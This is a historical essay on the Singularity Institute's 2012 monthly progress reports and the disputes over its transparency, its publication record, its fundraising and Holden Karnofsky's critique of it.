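# Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 Monthly Progress Reports for the Singularity Institute

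## What the reports were and why they began

The Singularity Institute was a small American charity that worked on the risks of artificial intelligence smarter than people. It began in 2000 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Between January and June 2012 it published six monthly progress reports on its blog. Each was a bulleted list of what the staff had done the month before, from papers and fundraising to bookkeeping and a new website. Luke Muehlhauser, the new executive director, started the series after concluding that supporters could not see what the institute was doing.

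### The institute in December 2011

Michael Anissimov's *A Brief Summary of Recent Happenings at the Singularity Institute* (2011), posted on 11 December by the charity's media director, is the best account of its position just before the series began. The institute had seven staff, about $500,000 in the bank and an annual payroll of about $350,000. Its yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit, had raised over $300,000 that autumn, with a third each from Jaan Tallinn, other donors and ticket sales. Anissimov thought the institute had almost enough money to get through the next year without adding researchers, which suggests that its yearly costs, including payroll, rent and events, were somewhat above $500,000.

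The seven staff members worked on a wide range of projects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, was building a course in reasoning skills with Anna Salamon for a separate organisation that later became the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Carl Shulman wrote papers and worked with the "optimal philanthropy" movement, whose members try to find the charities that do the most good per dollar. Amy Willey prepared the next Summit, Louie Helm handled donors and operations, and Anissimov and Muehlhauser were working on the website. A growing group of unpaid research associates helped from outside. The staff kept work logs, so the material for a monthly account already existed.

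Muehlhauser was very new to the institute. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011), he recalled that in March 2011, before he was an intern, he had written a post on how the institute could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals. The lack of such publications had been his biggest worry about it, but he changed his mind after hearing the staff's reasons for not pushing harder for them. By November he was running the institute, and its president, Michael Vassar, had moved on to help found a company called Personalized Medicine.

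### The question readers kept asking

Anissimov also posted his summary on LessWrong, a rationality forum that the institute maintained and where many of its donors read and wrote. Readers there vote posts and comments up or down. The summary scored 24 points. The top comment, in which a user called turchin asked only "What are you doing about FAI?", scored 44.

FAI stands for Friendly AI, the institute's term for a smarter-than-human AI designed to have good effects, and for the research needed to build one. Friendly AI was the reason the charity existed, but Anissimov's post hardly mentioned it. Muehlhauser replied that the main work on it at the time was a document describing the open problems, so that people anywhere could work on them, not just a small group at the institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Another reader, Normal_Anomaly, wanted to know the topics of the papers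 in progress, when they were expected to be finished and how they would help create a Friendly AI. A third, Bugmaster, joked that the institute seemed to exist to grow itself and was therefore approaching its own singularity.

The same complaint had come up the day before on the forum, where Muehlhauser, under the username lukeprog, had posted the transcript of the video answers. In the top comment on the transcript, bryjnar asked where the progress was if the institute was so focused on the most important problems in mathematics, computer science and philosophy. Muehlhauser wrote that he could not agree more about the need to publish, and that he talked about it "almost non-stop" inside the institute.

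XiXiDu then predicted that the institute would regard most real progress as too dangerous to release. Bryjnar answered that, if so, the institute needed to be taken seriously to attract money and researchers but could not show people the evidence that would persuade them. Outsiders would be unable to tell secrecy from an actual lack of rigour. Muehlhauser replied that he doubted most of the work was too dangerous to share, which committed him to showing some of it. He pointed to the planned list of open problems as proof that much could be done in public.

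The demand also came from outside the forum. Early in 2011 GiveWell (2011), which evaluates charities for donors, had interviewed the institute about its people, programmes and finances, and asked whether substantially more money would lead to substantially more activity. The institute answered that it had no immediate plans for more funding, apart from a project of Vassar's that needed some.

Bugmaster repeated the question, without the joke, for Muehlhauser's second set of answers to readers, in January 2012, asking what the institute actually did. Bugmaster wrote that the institute did not submit its work to peer scrutiny and had no practical applications to show. In Bugmaster's view, it was either doing no research on artificial general intelligence (AI about as broadly capable as a person) or keeping that research so secret that nobody could gauge it.

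Muehlhauser called this his own biggest concern, because the institute had done "so much invisible work lately". Its researchers had not written up some of their results, Yudkowsky's books on rationality had no publisher yet, the reasoning course was still in development, and most of Shulman's work among philanthropists happened out of sight. Donors could see only the Summit, a few papers a year, some web pages and forum posts, and a couple of training camps. Muehlhauser did not think that was good enough. He promised to favour projects that reduced risk and visibly did so, including more published papers, a new website and an annual report.

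Readers were not satisfied. One replied that Muehlhauser still had not explained what he meant by "research" and "work", and that this was "a major credibility issue" for a charity whose stated mission included Friendly AI research. Someone suggested publishing at least the titles of papers in progress. In a further comment, a reader asked for even one sentence naming a technical problem on which the staff had made progress. Muehlhauser answered "Fair enough" and listed some areas: decision theory, the problem of giving an AI human values, an outline of the field's sub-problems, and strategy.

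Muehlhauser admitted that more of the institute's effort had gone into movement-building (gathering supporters, donors and future researchers) than into cutting-edge research. He argued that three researchers could achieve more by building a platform on which twenty could work than by doing the research alone. He estimated that ten top researchers on academic salaries would cost tens of millions of dollars over a decade, which the institute could not raise without years of preparation. He counted the Summit, LessWrong, outreach and early papers as that preparation, which cost between $500,000 and $3 million a year. One reader thought the paragraph on movement-building was clear enough to belong in the mission statement, and asked when the institute would switch to doing mainly research. Muehlhauser replied that they were not precisely sure, and that it depended partly on funding.

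The coming monthly reports could show that people were busy, but Turchin, Bugmaster and the others wanted to know about progress on one technical problem. The executive director had just told them that most of the work was on something else.

### Six reports

The first report, MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012), appeared on 16 January. It opens with the complaint, in the voice of an unnamed supporter who admires the institute but asks "what exactly are they doing these days? I'm in the dark." Muehlhauser wrote that he heard this often, and with good reason, because the institute had communicated its progress poorly. He introduced monthly reports as the latest step in its efforts to be transparent, which already included the two sets of answers and a list of open research problems.

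Muehlhauser thought the problem was communication, while his harsher critics suspected that the institute had little research to communicate. The idea of regular reporting may predate the December complaints, since the institute later counted the series towards a goal in the strategic plan it had published in August 2011.

The later reports have the same title with the month changed. The January report came out on 5 February, the February report on 3 March, the March report (MIRI, 2012) on 6 April, the April report on 8 May and the May report on 16 June. Of the six reports, the middle four came out within about a week of the month's end, while the first and last took a little over two weeks.

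The reports after the first all follow much the same format. Each opens with links to the earlier reports and a line introducing what the institute did that month, followed by a series of bullets with short labels. Research articles usually have one bullet, and a second covers other writing, including blog posts, forum essays and, in April and May, Muehlhauser's published dialogues with AI researchers. A bullet for long-term projects covers the next Summit, the website and, in some months, the annual report or translations of Muehlhauser's online book *Facing the Singularity*. The plan for a separate rationality organisation always has its own bullet, under the successive names Rationality Org, Rationality Group and CFAR. One-off news also gets a bullet, such as a grant to a philosopher in February, or a list of new team members in January that includes the line on Vassar's formal departure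 as president.

The bullets name people, such as Amy Willey working on the Summit and Louie improving the accounts. With so few staff, this amounts to a rough record of who did what. The bullets show less clearly how far any project had progressed. The February, April and May reports all use the same words, that Willey "continued to work on" the Summit, and the new website was under way in every month from December to May.

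The bullet on meetings is the least informative. From January on, it consists largely of one sentence, repeated word for word, in which staff "met or spoke with dozens of advisors, supporters, and collaborators" about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) and how to make the institute more effective. Occasionally the bullet includes a specific fact, such as Shulman's two weeks in Oxford in February or the addition of Liron Shapira, a co-founder of the search company Quixey, as an adviser in April. Donors most needed detail here because the institute had just described movement-building as its main work.

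Beginning with the January report, the institute ended its reports by thanking its most active volunteers by name and apologising to anyone it had forgotten. The January list had nine names, February's had eleven, April's had eight and May's had six. David Althaus is on all four.

The reports also got shorter. December's runs to about 8,200 characters in seventeen bullets, and includes the donor database, a larger grant of free advertising from Google, the training of an outside treasurer, a new board member and a paragraph on unpublished research. It also lists the titles of unfinished papers, which the commenter on the January answers had asked for. January's report is about 5,200 characters, February's 4,600, April's 3,000 and May's 2,500, in seven bullets. They shrank partly because the first report had a backlog of news and an introduction, and because the winter fundraiser, which took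 up space in the first three, ended in February. But Muehlhauser also stopped explaining the work. In December he had said why early preparation mattered for the Summit and why a separate rationality organisation made sense, whereas a typical bullet in May recorded that work continued.

In July a monthly newsletter replaced the reports. The first issue, from MIRI (2012), went to subscribers by mailing list, with a greeting from Muehlhauser that referred readers to the "earlier monthly progress updates". It leads with a fundraising drive, followed by a featured donor, a featured video, a prize for a paper on AI safety, ways to volunteer and a list of technology news. It leaves out the reports' account of what each staff member did that month. Published a few weeks after the last report, the issue also lists monthly progress reports among the near-term goals from the 2011 plan that the institute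 believed it had met.

### Where they appeared, and who wrote them

All six reports appeared on the institute's blog. Readers mentioned them on LessWrong at least twice. In March 2012, one reader started a thread to thank the staff and mentioned the new reports in it. In June, another linked to the May report "in an unofficial capacity" to remind Muehlhauser to post it on the forum too.

The June thread drew 9 points and 12 comments, almost none of them about the institute's work that month. The person who posted the link was pleased to discover Shulman's blog, but thought any work good enough for a monthly report also belonged on LessWrong. Others wondered why so many forum members kept separate blogs without cross-posting. One suggested that the posts felt off-topic for the forum, and commenters began compiling a list of members' blogs.

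Muehlhauser seems to have posted the reports only on the blog, where the people who had been asking the question were less likely to see them. No copy that he posted on LessWrong himself has been found. The forum's listings for the days just after the December, January and April reports have none, though he was posting there often in two of those weeks. He did use the forum for other announcements. On 16 January, the day of the first report, he shared a link to an interview he had given, and on 5 February, the day of the second, he advertised for remote researchers.

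The charity was called the Singularity Institute throughout 2012, but the surviving pages of the reports have "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" in their titles and text because someone substituted the later name after the change. The replacement was incomplete. In the December report, Muehlhauser is executive director of the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute (SI)", and "SI staff" remains in all the later reports whose meetings bullet is quoted above. In the January answers to readers, the heading "Singularity Institute Activities" on LessWrong has become "Machine Intelligence Research Institute Activities" in MIRI's blog listing.

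The second oddity is that the blog's author page for Helm includes the reports for January to April. That page also includes the January answers to readers, which are certainly Muehlhauser's, since he introduces them as his second set as executive director. So Helm may be named only because he uploaded the posts, or because they ended up under his account when the site changed.

Muehlhauser clearly wrote the December report, which is not on Helm's page. He describes his appointment in the first person, then tells readers that he will call himself "Luke" from then on, for clarity. The later reports continue in the third person, with "Luke" as one name among several, so going by the wording, either man could have written them. Muehlhauser began the series and took public responsibility for it, and he probably wrote or closely directed the later reports, but the byline is not enough to confirm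 this.

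## How the reports accounted for research, and what readers disputed

Readers had asked for evidence of progress on Friendly AI. Each month the institute gave them a list of titles that included both journal articles and advice on procrastination.

### What the institute listed

Academic papers were a small part of the list, and most of them were unfinished. In December MIRI named three in progress. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon were writing "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", an overview of the possibility that AI able to improve itself would quickly surpass people. Carl Shulman was working with two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, on "Arms Races and Intelligence Explosions" with Stuart Armstrong and on "How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?" with Nick Bostrom. By the end of January, according to MIRI's next report, Shulman and Bostrom had submitted the final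 version of their paper to the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. In February Muehlhauser and Salamon released a draft of their overview, which was due to appear in a Springer book, *The Singularity Hypothesis*.

Comparing the reports therefore shows that two of the three papers advanced. The arms race paper appears in the December and January reports but is missing, without explanation, from those for February, April and May. It is also not among the institute's publications for 2012.

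MIRI gave readers less detail about each research project as the number of projects grew. By April, Muehlhauser was developing nearly a dozen papers with various co-authors, but MIRI did not name them. It listed his newly published bibliography on AI risk and two forthcoming papers on digital minds by Kaj Sotala, a new research associate. Its May report listed one of the papers in progress, "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk".

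The institute produced far more popular writing than academic work. In December Muehlhauser wrote six chapters of his online book *Facing the Singularity* and three LessWrong posts. In January he wrote two more chapters and four more posts, and Salamon wrote one post. The January report lists these pieces, including "Leveling Up in Rationality", in a single "Articles" bullet with the submission to the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The February report includes "My Algorithm for Beating Procrastination" and four pieces by Shulman for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, one of them on how hard it is to become Britain's prime minister. In May Shulman wrote about what people could eat during an impact winter, the dark and cold that would follow an asteroid strike.

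Some of the forum posts were closer to research. For example, Muehlhauser's "So You Want to Save the World" set out broad categories of open questions, and he wrote a short tutorial on preferences in AI. But most of the popular writing had little to do with the technical problems that turchin and others had asked about.

The institute also paid for one piece of outside work, giving the philosopher Rachael Briggs $20,000 in February to write a paper on timeless decision theory. This is Yudkowsky's proposal that an agent should choose as if it were deciding the output of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning occurs, including in another agent's accurate prediction of it. *The Philosopher's Annual* had twice named a paper by Briggs among the ten best of its year.

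The grant came close to what one critic had wanted. In the December discussion of lukeprog's video answers, bryjnar had called Yudkowsky's draft on the theory a step in the right direction, but thought it should be tightened and submitted to an academic journal. It is unclear what the grant produced. MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser's account of that year's Friendly AI research, does not list a paper by Briggs. It credits Alex Altair, then a researcher at the institute, with a more succinct and formal presentation of the problem in April 2013.

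Work was hardest for readers to judge when there was no text to read. The December report has a bullet for "unpublished research" on eleven topics, including population ethics, brain-computer interfaces, nuclear extinction risks and decision theories. Muehlhauser explained there that most of the institute's research took one to three years to be published as a paper, if it ever was. Readers could look up only one item in the bullet, a research associate's LessWrong post about a mathematical model of a decision theory. In January the staff also spent dozens of hours discussing strategy, and at one point consulted more than a dozen "elite mathematicians". The report lists the questions they discussed, such as which good futures were most probable, but the only result it gives is that their opinions seemed more unified than before.

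### The publication count

The institute did offer one measure that outsiders could check, its number of peer-reviewed papers. The March report from MIRI (2012) opened with the "fun fact" that its research fellows and associates had more such papers "forthcoming" for 2012 than they had published in the institute's entire history before that. A LessWrong post listed five titles from 2000 to 2011, four by Yudkowsky and one by Daniel Dewey, a research associate, and eight so far for 2012. Counting only staff, the post found four papers for each period and said the result might be a tie.

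Muehlhauser wrote in a later update that many of the papers had moved to 2013 because of "the endless delays of the academic publishing world". Four of the original eight appeared on time.

| Paper on the original 2012 list | Authors | Published in 2012? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import | Muehlhauser and Salamon | No |
| The Singularity and Machine Ethics | Muehlhauser and Helm | No |
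| The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | Bostrom and Yudkowsky | No |
| Artificial General Intelligence and the Human Mental Model | Yampolskiy and Fox | No |
| Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence | Yampolskiy and Fox | Yes |
| How Hard is Artificial Intelligence? | Shulman and Bostrom | Yes |
| Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads and Digital Minds | Sotala | Yes |
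| Coalescing Minds | Sotala | Yes |

Four papers that were not on the list made up for the loss. Dewey published one and Bill Hibbard, another associate, published two, all in the proceedings of the same conference on artificial general intelligence. Armstrong and Sotala published the fourth, on the poor record of predictions about AI. The institute's remote contractors had been looking for such predictions in April, so their work may have contributed to that paper. The total for 2012 was again eight, and the claim holds by eight to five when fellows and associates are counted together.

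The staff count is weaker. The update lists four publications by research fellows in 2012, equal to the staff total for all earlier years, but three of the four are Sotala's. The institute hired him only late in 2012, and his two papers on digital minds were already forthcoming when the April report introduced him as a new associate. Of the four staff papers on the original list, only Shulman's paper with Bostrom came out in 2012.

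The delays were not necessarily the authors' fault, since three of the four late papers were chapters in the same Springer book and the fourth was for a Cambridge handbook. But Muehlhauser was less careful in July, when he reviewed the institute's progress against its strategic plan. He wrote that it "has" more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all past years combined, omitting the word "forthcoming" though several had not yet appeared.

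Five papers in twelve years was also a low bar, and peer review did not make a paper Friendly AI research. Muehlhauser's list of the institute's Friendly AI work from 2000 to 2012, written for MIRI's later review, included no paper published in 2012, the record year for publications. He summarized the public part of that work as a few non-technical pieces, some philosophical writing on timeless decision theory and three "somewhat technical" papers by Dewey and Peter de Blanc, a former researcher. His definition was narrow, roughly what Yudkowsky would count as Friendly AI research, but the critics had been asking about that kind of research.

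One reader made a similar point about the papers themselves, complaining on the forum that most of the institute's recent ones had neither experiments nor proofs and were closer to philosophical essays. This reader hoped for mathematical results, which seemed to them the only way to make real progress towards a provably friendly AI. Another took issue with "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence", in which Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox argued that research on general AI was unethical without careful safety design and proposed review boards to oversee it. The reader objected that such boards would slow the researchers who obeyed them, letting others build general AI first, and asked who would make sure the boards could be trusted.

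### The argument over "unpublished research"

The longest exchange about the reports took place in a LessWrong thread thanking the institute's staff, which a reader started in early March, less than a week after the February report. The reader felt that the forum spent a fair amount of time criticising the institute, even though the institute's work was probably very important.

Another reader then quoted a paragraph from the institute's blog, according to which researchers had done unpublished research that month on twelve topics. These included connectomics (the mapping of connections in the brain), technological unemployment, mathematical psychology, nuclear risk and the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that was then one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The reader wrote that significant progress on even some of these topics would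 bring the researchers fame and improve the future of humanity, and asked when the institute would publish the work.

Muehlhauser replied that most of this research consisted of finding out what was already known, so that the institute could apply it to questions about AI risk. Nuclear risk was the only listed topic on which he thought the staff plausibly knew something that scientists did not.

A user called shminux answered that this was a literature review, which comes before research on a topic and is not research itself. Shminux argued that non-experts who announced research on the Riemann hypothesis would look like cranks, but that an analysis of whether the hypothesis mattered for proving an AI friendly would sound more reasonable. Someone, apparently Muehlhauser, defended the wording, saying that "research" covers both studying the literature and contributing to it, and that people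 say "original research" when they mean the second.

The other readers mostly sided with shminux. One pointed out that "researched topic X" suggests reading about it, but "did unpublished research on topic X" suggests results good enough to publish. A second thought the monthly report format made this worse, because people read it as a list of achievements and expect the best work of the month. A third said that in the sciences "research" always means original research. One reader advised the institute to write "we reviewed literature on X" and perhaps to edit the paragraph out.

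Someone may have taken that advice. The paragraph is missing from the surviving copies of the January and February reports, and December's bullet on unpublished research lists different topics. The February report is the most likely source, since it was the newest when the thread began. But a reader linked to the March report in the thread on or after 6 April, so the quotation could have come from that one. It is unclear which report it was, or whether anyone removed the paragraph because of the complaint.

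The readers had the stronger argument about wording. A donor could not have guessed from the paragraph that the staff had been reading widely, though that is a sensible use of time for people trying to forecast AI. Muehlhauser later used more precise terms. In MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014), he defined "expository research" as work that consolidates and clarifies existing research, and gave "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" as an example. He still counted it as research because explaining ideas clearly and finding the relevant sources often took a lot of work.

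The reader who had asked about publication also suggested that the institute could sell some of this applied research to fund its work. Muehlhauser answered that there were much better ways to make money, and that people who shared the institute's values but were not needed on its staff should take well-paid jobs and donate. The reader still argued that algorithmic information theory alone ought to have practical uses, and that a breakthrough in any of these fields would make talented people notice the institute.

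Muehlhauser then said the institute had been seriously discussing one of the reader's suggestions, "but I shall not reveal which". It would help recruit a Friendly AI team, which he called the "major bottleneck". He said such a team would cost about $5 million to $20 million a year, a trivial amount for the world economy. The scarce resource was people who had the ability of a young John Conway, the mathematician who invented the Game of Life, and who could be persuaded that Friendly AI was the most important thing they could do. Their number looked "frighteningly close to 0". If the institute could find nine, he did not expect trouble getting a few billionaires to fund them.

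This was a change of emphasis from January, when he had said that the institute could not raise the money for ten top researchers without years of preparation. Now he expected the money to come once the researchers were found. His readers thought he had made recruitment harder than necessary. John_Maxwell_IV said that Google presumably employed a few young Conways who did not think Google was the most important thing in their lives, and suggested a team at a prestigious university with comparable pay and standing. The reader who had proposed selling research argued that talented people join an organisation because the work is exciting or because it pays well. Since the institute had no world-changing achievement to show and did not plan one soon, at least publicly, this reader concluded that it would have to attract them with pay.

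Muehlhauser said there was too much to explain and invited the reader to raise the subject again when he wrote about building a team. The April report describes one step towards finding such people. Several staff members were working with research associate Paul Christiano on SPARC, a rationality camp for high school students with exceptional mathematical ability. The institute hoped the camp would help it find young talent for its research.

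### What became of "Open Problems in Friendly AI"

Mathematicians could not start work on Friendly AI until someone told them what the problems were. In his *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (2012), Muehlhauser recalled suggesting a technical document of that name describing them soon after he arrived as an intern in April 2011. In December 2011 he told bryjnar that it was the only paper he was working on that could be significant research progress. In June 2012 it was still a proposal. Yudkowsky would spend a month writing a series of posts for LessWrong, and a team of about ten would then spend several months turning them into an academic document. Muehlhauser estimated that the project would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000 for other researchers.

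The proposal named five of the problems. One was to build a "non-Cartesian" version of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. The standard method treats the predictor as outside the world it predicts, whereas a real AI would be part of that world. Another was to model the economics of systems that improve themselves, including how fast their abilities might grow.

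Even this short list gave readers enough detail to make technical objections, which the monthly reports had not. One commenter argued that an existing decision theory already solved one of the problems well enough. Another doubted that Muehlhauser knew what Solomonoff induction was. A third was uncomfortable with his statement that much of the research agenda should stay secret, for the same reasons that the DNA of a synthetic supervirus should. He had sounded more relaxed about secrecy in December, when XiXiDu predicted that the institute would withhold most of its progress.

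In his July review of the strategic plan, Muehlhauser told readers to expect Yudkowsky's series to start in late August. In late September, a reader noted the date and asked whether anyone was still developing the series.

Yudkowsky began with a different series to prepare readers for the promised one. Its first post, Yudkowsky's *The Useful Idea of Truth* (2012), explains what it means for a belief to be true and why even an AI that never talked to anyone would benefit from the concept. Later posts covered causal diagrams, the nature of proof and Gödel's theorems, according to the contents list edited by Pace, Miller and lukeprog (2013). Some of this material later served as background for one of the technical papers, but the series did not list open problems.

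The problems started to appear in 2013 as separate publications. Yudkowsky's first numbered instalment was on the economics of self-improvement, which Muehlhauser classed as strategy rather than Friendly AI theory. The second, a draft of about 20,000 words by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, came out in June and concerned an AI that will rewrite itself only if it can prove the new version acceptable. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. The AI therefore cannot show that a successor which reasons by the same rules is trustworthy. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around this in simplified settings, but left open how an AI that reasons with probabilities should decide.

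That paper took about two months of researchers' time, so the institute tried a less time-consuming method. Yudkowsky would write rough notes in a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger and others would turn them into LessWrong posts. At an October 2013 meeting, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky said his next task was still to describe a bunch of open problems "as quickly as possible". The first post produced this way, on the problem of a predictor that is part of its own world, appeared in December, sixteen months after the date Muehlhauser had first given.

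By then the institute had delivered much of the promised content, but late and in pieces. The original plan was for a single academic document, which MIRI's review of the year does not mention. Muehlhauser judged that the institute had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all earlier years combined. But the top researchers he hoped to work with most often told him that the work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to be worth the effort of understanding.

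## Fundraising and internal repairs

Fundraising was the only subject for which the monthly reports gave a target, a running total and a deadline. Readers who could not tell how the research was going could still see whether donors were funding it.

### The winter fundraiser

The institute began its winter fundraiser on 27 December 2011 and hoped to raise $100,000 by 20 January. According to the notice on MIRI's blog, the money would go towards a redesigned website, new research papers and a bigger Singularity Summit. When the December report came out, four days before the deadline, donors had given a little over $40,000.

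In its January report, published on 5 February, MIRI was still about $30,000 short and gave the deadline as 20 February, without saying that it had moved the date. The drive ended with $143,048.84 after 56 days, so about half of the money came in roughly the last two weeks. In the February report, MIRI thanked supporters but did not explain the late rush. A few large gifts could account for it, or people may have waited for the deadline.

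The total equaled about five months of the institute's payroll. The institute already had roughly $500,000 in the bank and was in no danger of closing, but it depended heavily on a few donors. Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong reader who was deciding whether to donate, had gone through its tax filings for *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). He found that three people had given $323,000 between them in 2007, though he had expected many small donors, and that the institute did not have enough in reserve for a year's operations. He still thought its finances were sound and decided to give.

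Reinhart also suggested that the institute itemise its programme spending and occasionally tell donors what Yudkowsky and the other researchers were working on. The monthly reports partly met the second suggestion, but those for December, January, February and May don't break down spending.

### The faults behind the repairs

The reports usually recorded a repair without describing the fault. In January and February, for example, Helm was improving the accounts, but the reports did not explain what was wrong with them. Muehlhauser was much franker in May, when he posted a before-and-after list as a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a long critique by GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky.

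The most serious fault was that nobody had watched the money closely. Two former employees had stolen $118,803, a theft the institute reported in its tax filing for 2009. Staff later merged the bank accounts so that there were fewer to watch, and three or four people checked them regularly. Amy Willey, who joined in December 2009, was largely responsible for these changes, so the repair may have started well before Muehlhauser took over. In December 2011 the institute also began training a treasurer from outside the staff, Jesse Liptrap, a bioinformatician at Berkeley whom MIRI described as a long-time donor and friend.

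The bookkeeping was poor too. The institute had ignored its accountant's recommendations and kept almost no record of what its major projects cost. By May 2012 Muehlhauser had spreadsheets of project costs and shared a summary with the board. In July the institute was still interviewing bookkeepers.

The Singularity Institute lacked a usable donor database until Helm finished one in December. The database imported payments automatically from PayPal and Google Checkout, so staff could see who their supporters were. Anissimov wrote personal notes to hundreds of past donors that month. By the end of January he had thanked everyone who gave in 2011, and Muehlhauser asked anyone who had been missed to email Anissimov.

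Muehlhauser thought the staff had previously worked with very little management. Now they all sent him their work logs, and he shared his own with them and the board. He often set deadlines, but he did not write job descriptions, because roles changed too quickly at such a small charity.

Staff had been doing nearly all the work, including tasks that needed none of their expertise. In February, on Helm's advice, MIRI announced that hourly contractors and volunteers, most of them remote, would eventually do most of it. These workers would research, edit and typeset papers while the core staff did what "only they can do". Muehlhauser was soon directing a dozen papers this way and expected to contribute 5% to 20% of the hours on each. One LessWrong reader was suspicious of papers written with so little of his involvement, and thought the institute seemed "totally unlike scientists".

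By July the new website had a page with the institute's tax forms back to 2000 and its standard policies, including one on conflicts of interest. The forms had not been secret before, but Reinhart had to look for them on other organisations' websites and had no data for the first two years.

Google had been donating $10,000 worth of advertising a month to the institute, and by December Helm and others had improved the advertisements enough to qualify for $40,000 a month. This repair had the largest dollar figure, at a face value of $480,000 a year, well above the payroll, but the institute could spend it only on Google advertisements. MIRI listed the increase among its achievements in July but didn't say how many visitors or donors it had brought in.

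Four slower projects also recur in the institute's accounts of its work.

| Project | Winter 2011–12 | May 2012 report | July 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New website | Designer programming the site in December | In progress | Launched |
| Annual report | Begun in December | In progress | Not mentioned |
| Yudkowsky's first rationality book | Proposal finished in December | Not mentioned | On hold |
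| External audit | Already a goal in the 2011 plan | Not mentioned | Not possible until a bookkeeper had improved the accounts |

No published copy of the annual report has been found, although Muehlhauser had promised one in January and MIRI still had Anissimov working on it in May. The book's delay is surprising because in December it was "already mostly written" and the institute was looking for an agent. By July, Yudkowsky had moved on to other projects, and the institute had put a best-selling science author on retainer to work on his books, probably from late autumn.

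### Karnofsky's critique

Karnofsky posted his critique on LessWrong on 11 May, three days after the April report. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the institute, and he wanted to explain why GiveWell would not recommend donating to it. Much of the post is about AI, but Paul Crowley, a forum member, reposted the part about the institute's competence as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* (2012) so that people could discuss it separately.

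Karnofsky thought the monthly reports and the strategic plan had made the institute more transparent. But he still saw "no clear metrics or goals by which SI is committing to be measured", except very basic ones, such as designing a new website, and very vague ones, such as publishing more papers. The criticism was fair, since little in the reports apart from the fundraiser had a target or a date.

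Most of Karnofsky's other objections concerned the institute's longer record. It had written an enormous amount without, in his view, making its arguments clear. It had few impressive endorsements, and its two best-known supporters, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, seemed to disagree with its views in public. The staff appeared to believe they were unusually rational, but could not point to the achievements he would expect of unusually rational people, such as successful businesses or prestigious awards. He worried that this belief led them to dismiss critics and to hire people who already agreed with them.

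He also shared the forum's old complaint that the institute spent most of its time on things other than Friendly AI, including forum posts, rationality training and popular books. The theft, which equalled more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget, bothered him too, as did the lack of a satisfactory public explanation. He advised donors who cared about the risk of human extinction to use a donor-advised fund, from which they could recommend grants to other organisations later.

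Karnofsky had a better opinion of the new leadership. He thought Muehlhauser and Helm were more interested in transparency, and he expected some improvement, but they had been in charge too briefly for him to judge the institute by them.

Muehlhauser had read a draft and agreed that each complaint was either correct, especially about past competence, or one the institute had not answered clearly in writing. In the comments he disagreed with Yudkowsky, who had written that the institute could not have made its recent improvements with the funding it had in earlier years. Muehlhauser pointed out that the donor database, the strategic plan and the monthly reports had cost very little, and that a beginner's guide to running charities covered much of what the institute had neglected. When he phoned the institute's advisers as its new executive director, most told him that nobody from the institute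 had ever asked them for advice.

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant something else. He had known that he could not run the organisation, and the people he hoped would do it had not succeeded either. Donations had kept the institute going long enough to take a chance on Muehlhauser.

One commenter, who had watched Wikimedia and other charities struggle to become professional, thought such mistakes were normal. Another asked whether people who had overlooked basic books on management might also be overlooking the basics when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. This was a reasonable worry for donors, few of whom could check the technical work themselves. A third thought the first replies could sound as if the institute were boasting that it was no longer completely incompetent.

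Muehlhauser answered the organisational objections one by one on 10 July, in his *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). He agreed that the arguments needed to be clearer and that the endorsements were weak, partly because the institute had not tried very hard to get them. He thought developing commercial products, one of Karnofsky's suggested tests, would distract from the mission. He argued that rationality only weakly predicted success in life, but admitted that the staff, himself included, had often overestimated how rational they were.

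Muehlhauser explained the lack of Friendly AI research as he had in January, by arguing that movement-building had to come first. He also gave more detail about the theft. Courts had ordered both former employees to repay everything, but the institute had so far recovered only several thousand dollars. On the donor-advised fund, he thought reforming the institute would be easier than starting a replacement, because it already had experienced staff, supporters and donors.

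The critique received 1,277 comments and a score of 323, while the June thread about the May report received 12 comments. These counts are not entirely comparable, because the reports were on the institute's own blog and much of the argument with Karnofsky was about AI. Crowley's repost, which covered only the institute's competence, received just 11 comments, though people may have preferred to discuss that subject under the original post.

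### Putting prices on projects

In late May Muehlhauser began a series of forum posts on what donors could fund, collected as *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction* (2012). In early 2011 the institute had told GiveWell that it had almost no plans for extra money. It now had a list of possible projects but had not yet decided which to fund.

The first post, *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* (2012), proposed an online encyclopedia with well over a hundred articles by selected authors. Muehlhauser roughly estimated that it would cost $48,000 for staff time, $384,000 for remote researchers and writers, and $30,000 for design and hosting. The total, $462,000 over two years, was more than three times what the winter drive had raised.

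The staff estimate also contains a mistake. Muehlhauser allowed for 1,920 hours, which he described as 80 hours a week for 24 months, but that would be more than 8,000 hours. The 1,920 figure fits 80 hours a month. If he meant 80 a week, staff time at the same hourly rate would cost about $208,000.

Several readers liked the idea. Others doubted that a wiki suited original research, or expected it to be abandoned like many other wikis. One preferred that the staff just write down their unpublished ideas, and complained that Muehlhauser's series on the forum tended to cover the basics and then trail off before "the good stuff". Kaj Sotala pointed out that almost any use of money can sound attractive, and asked what the main alternatives were.

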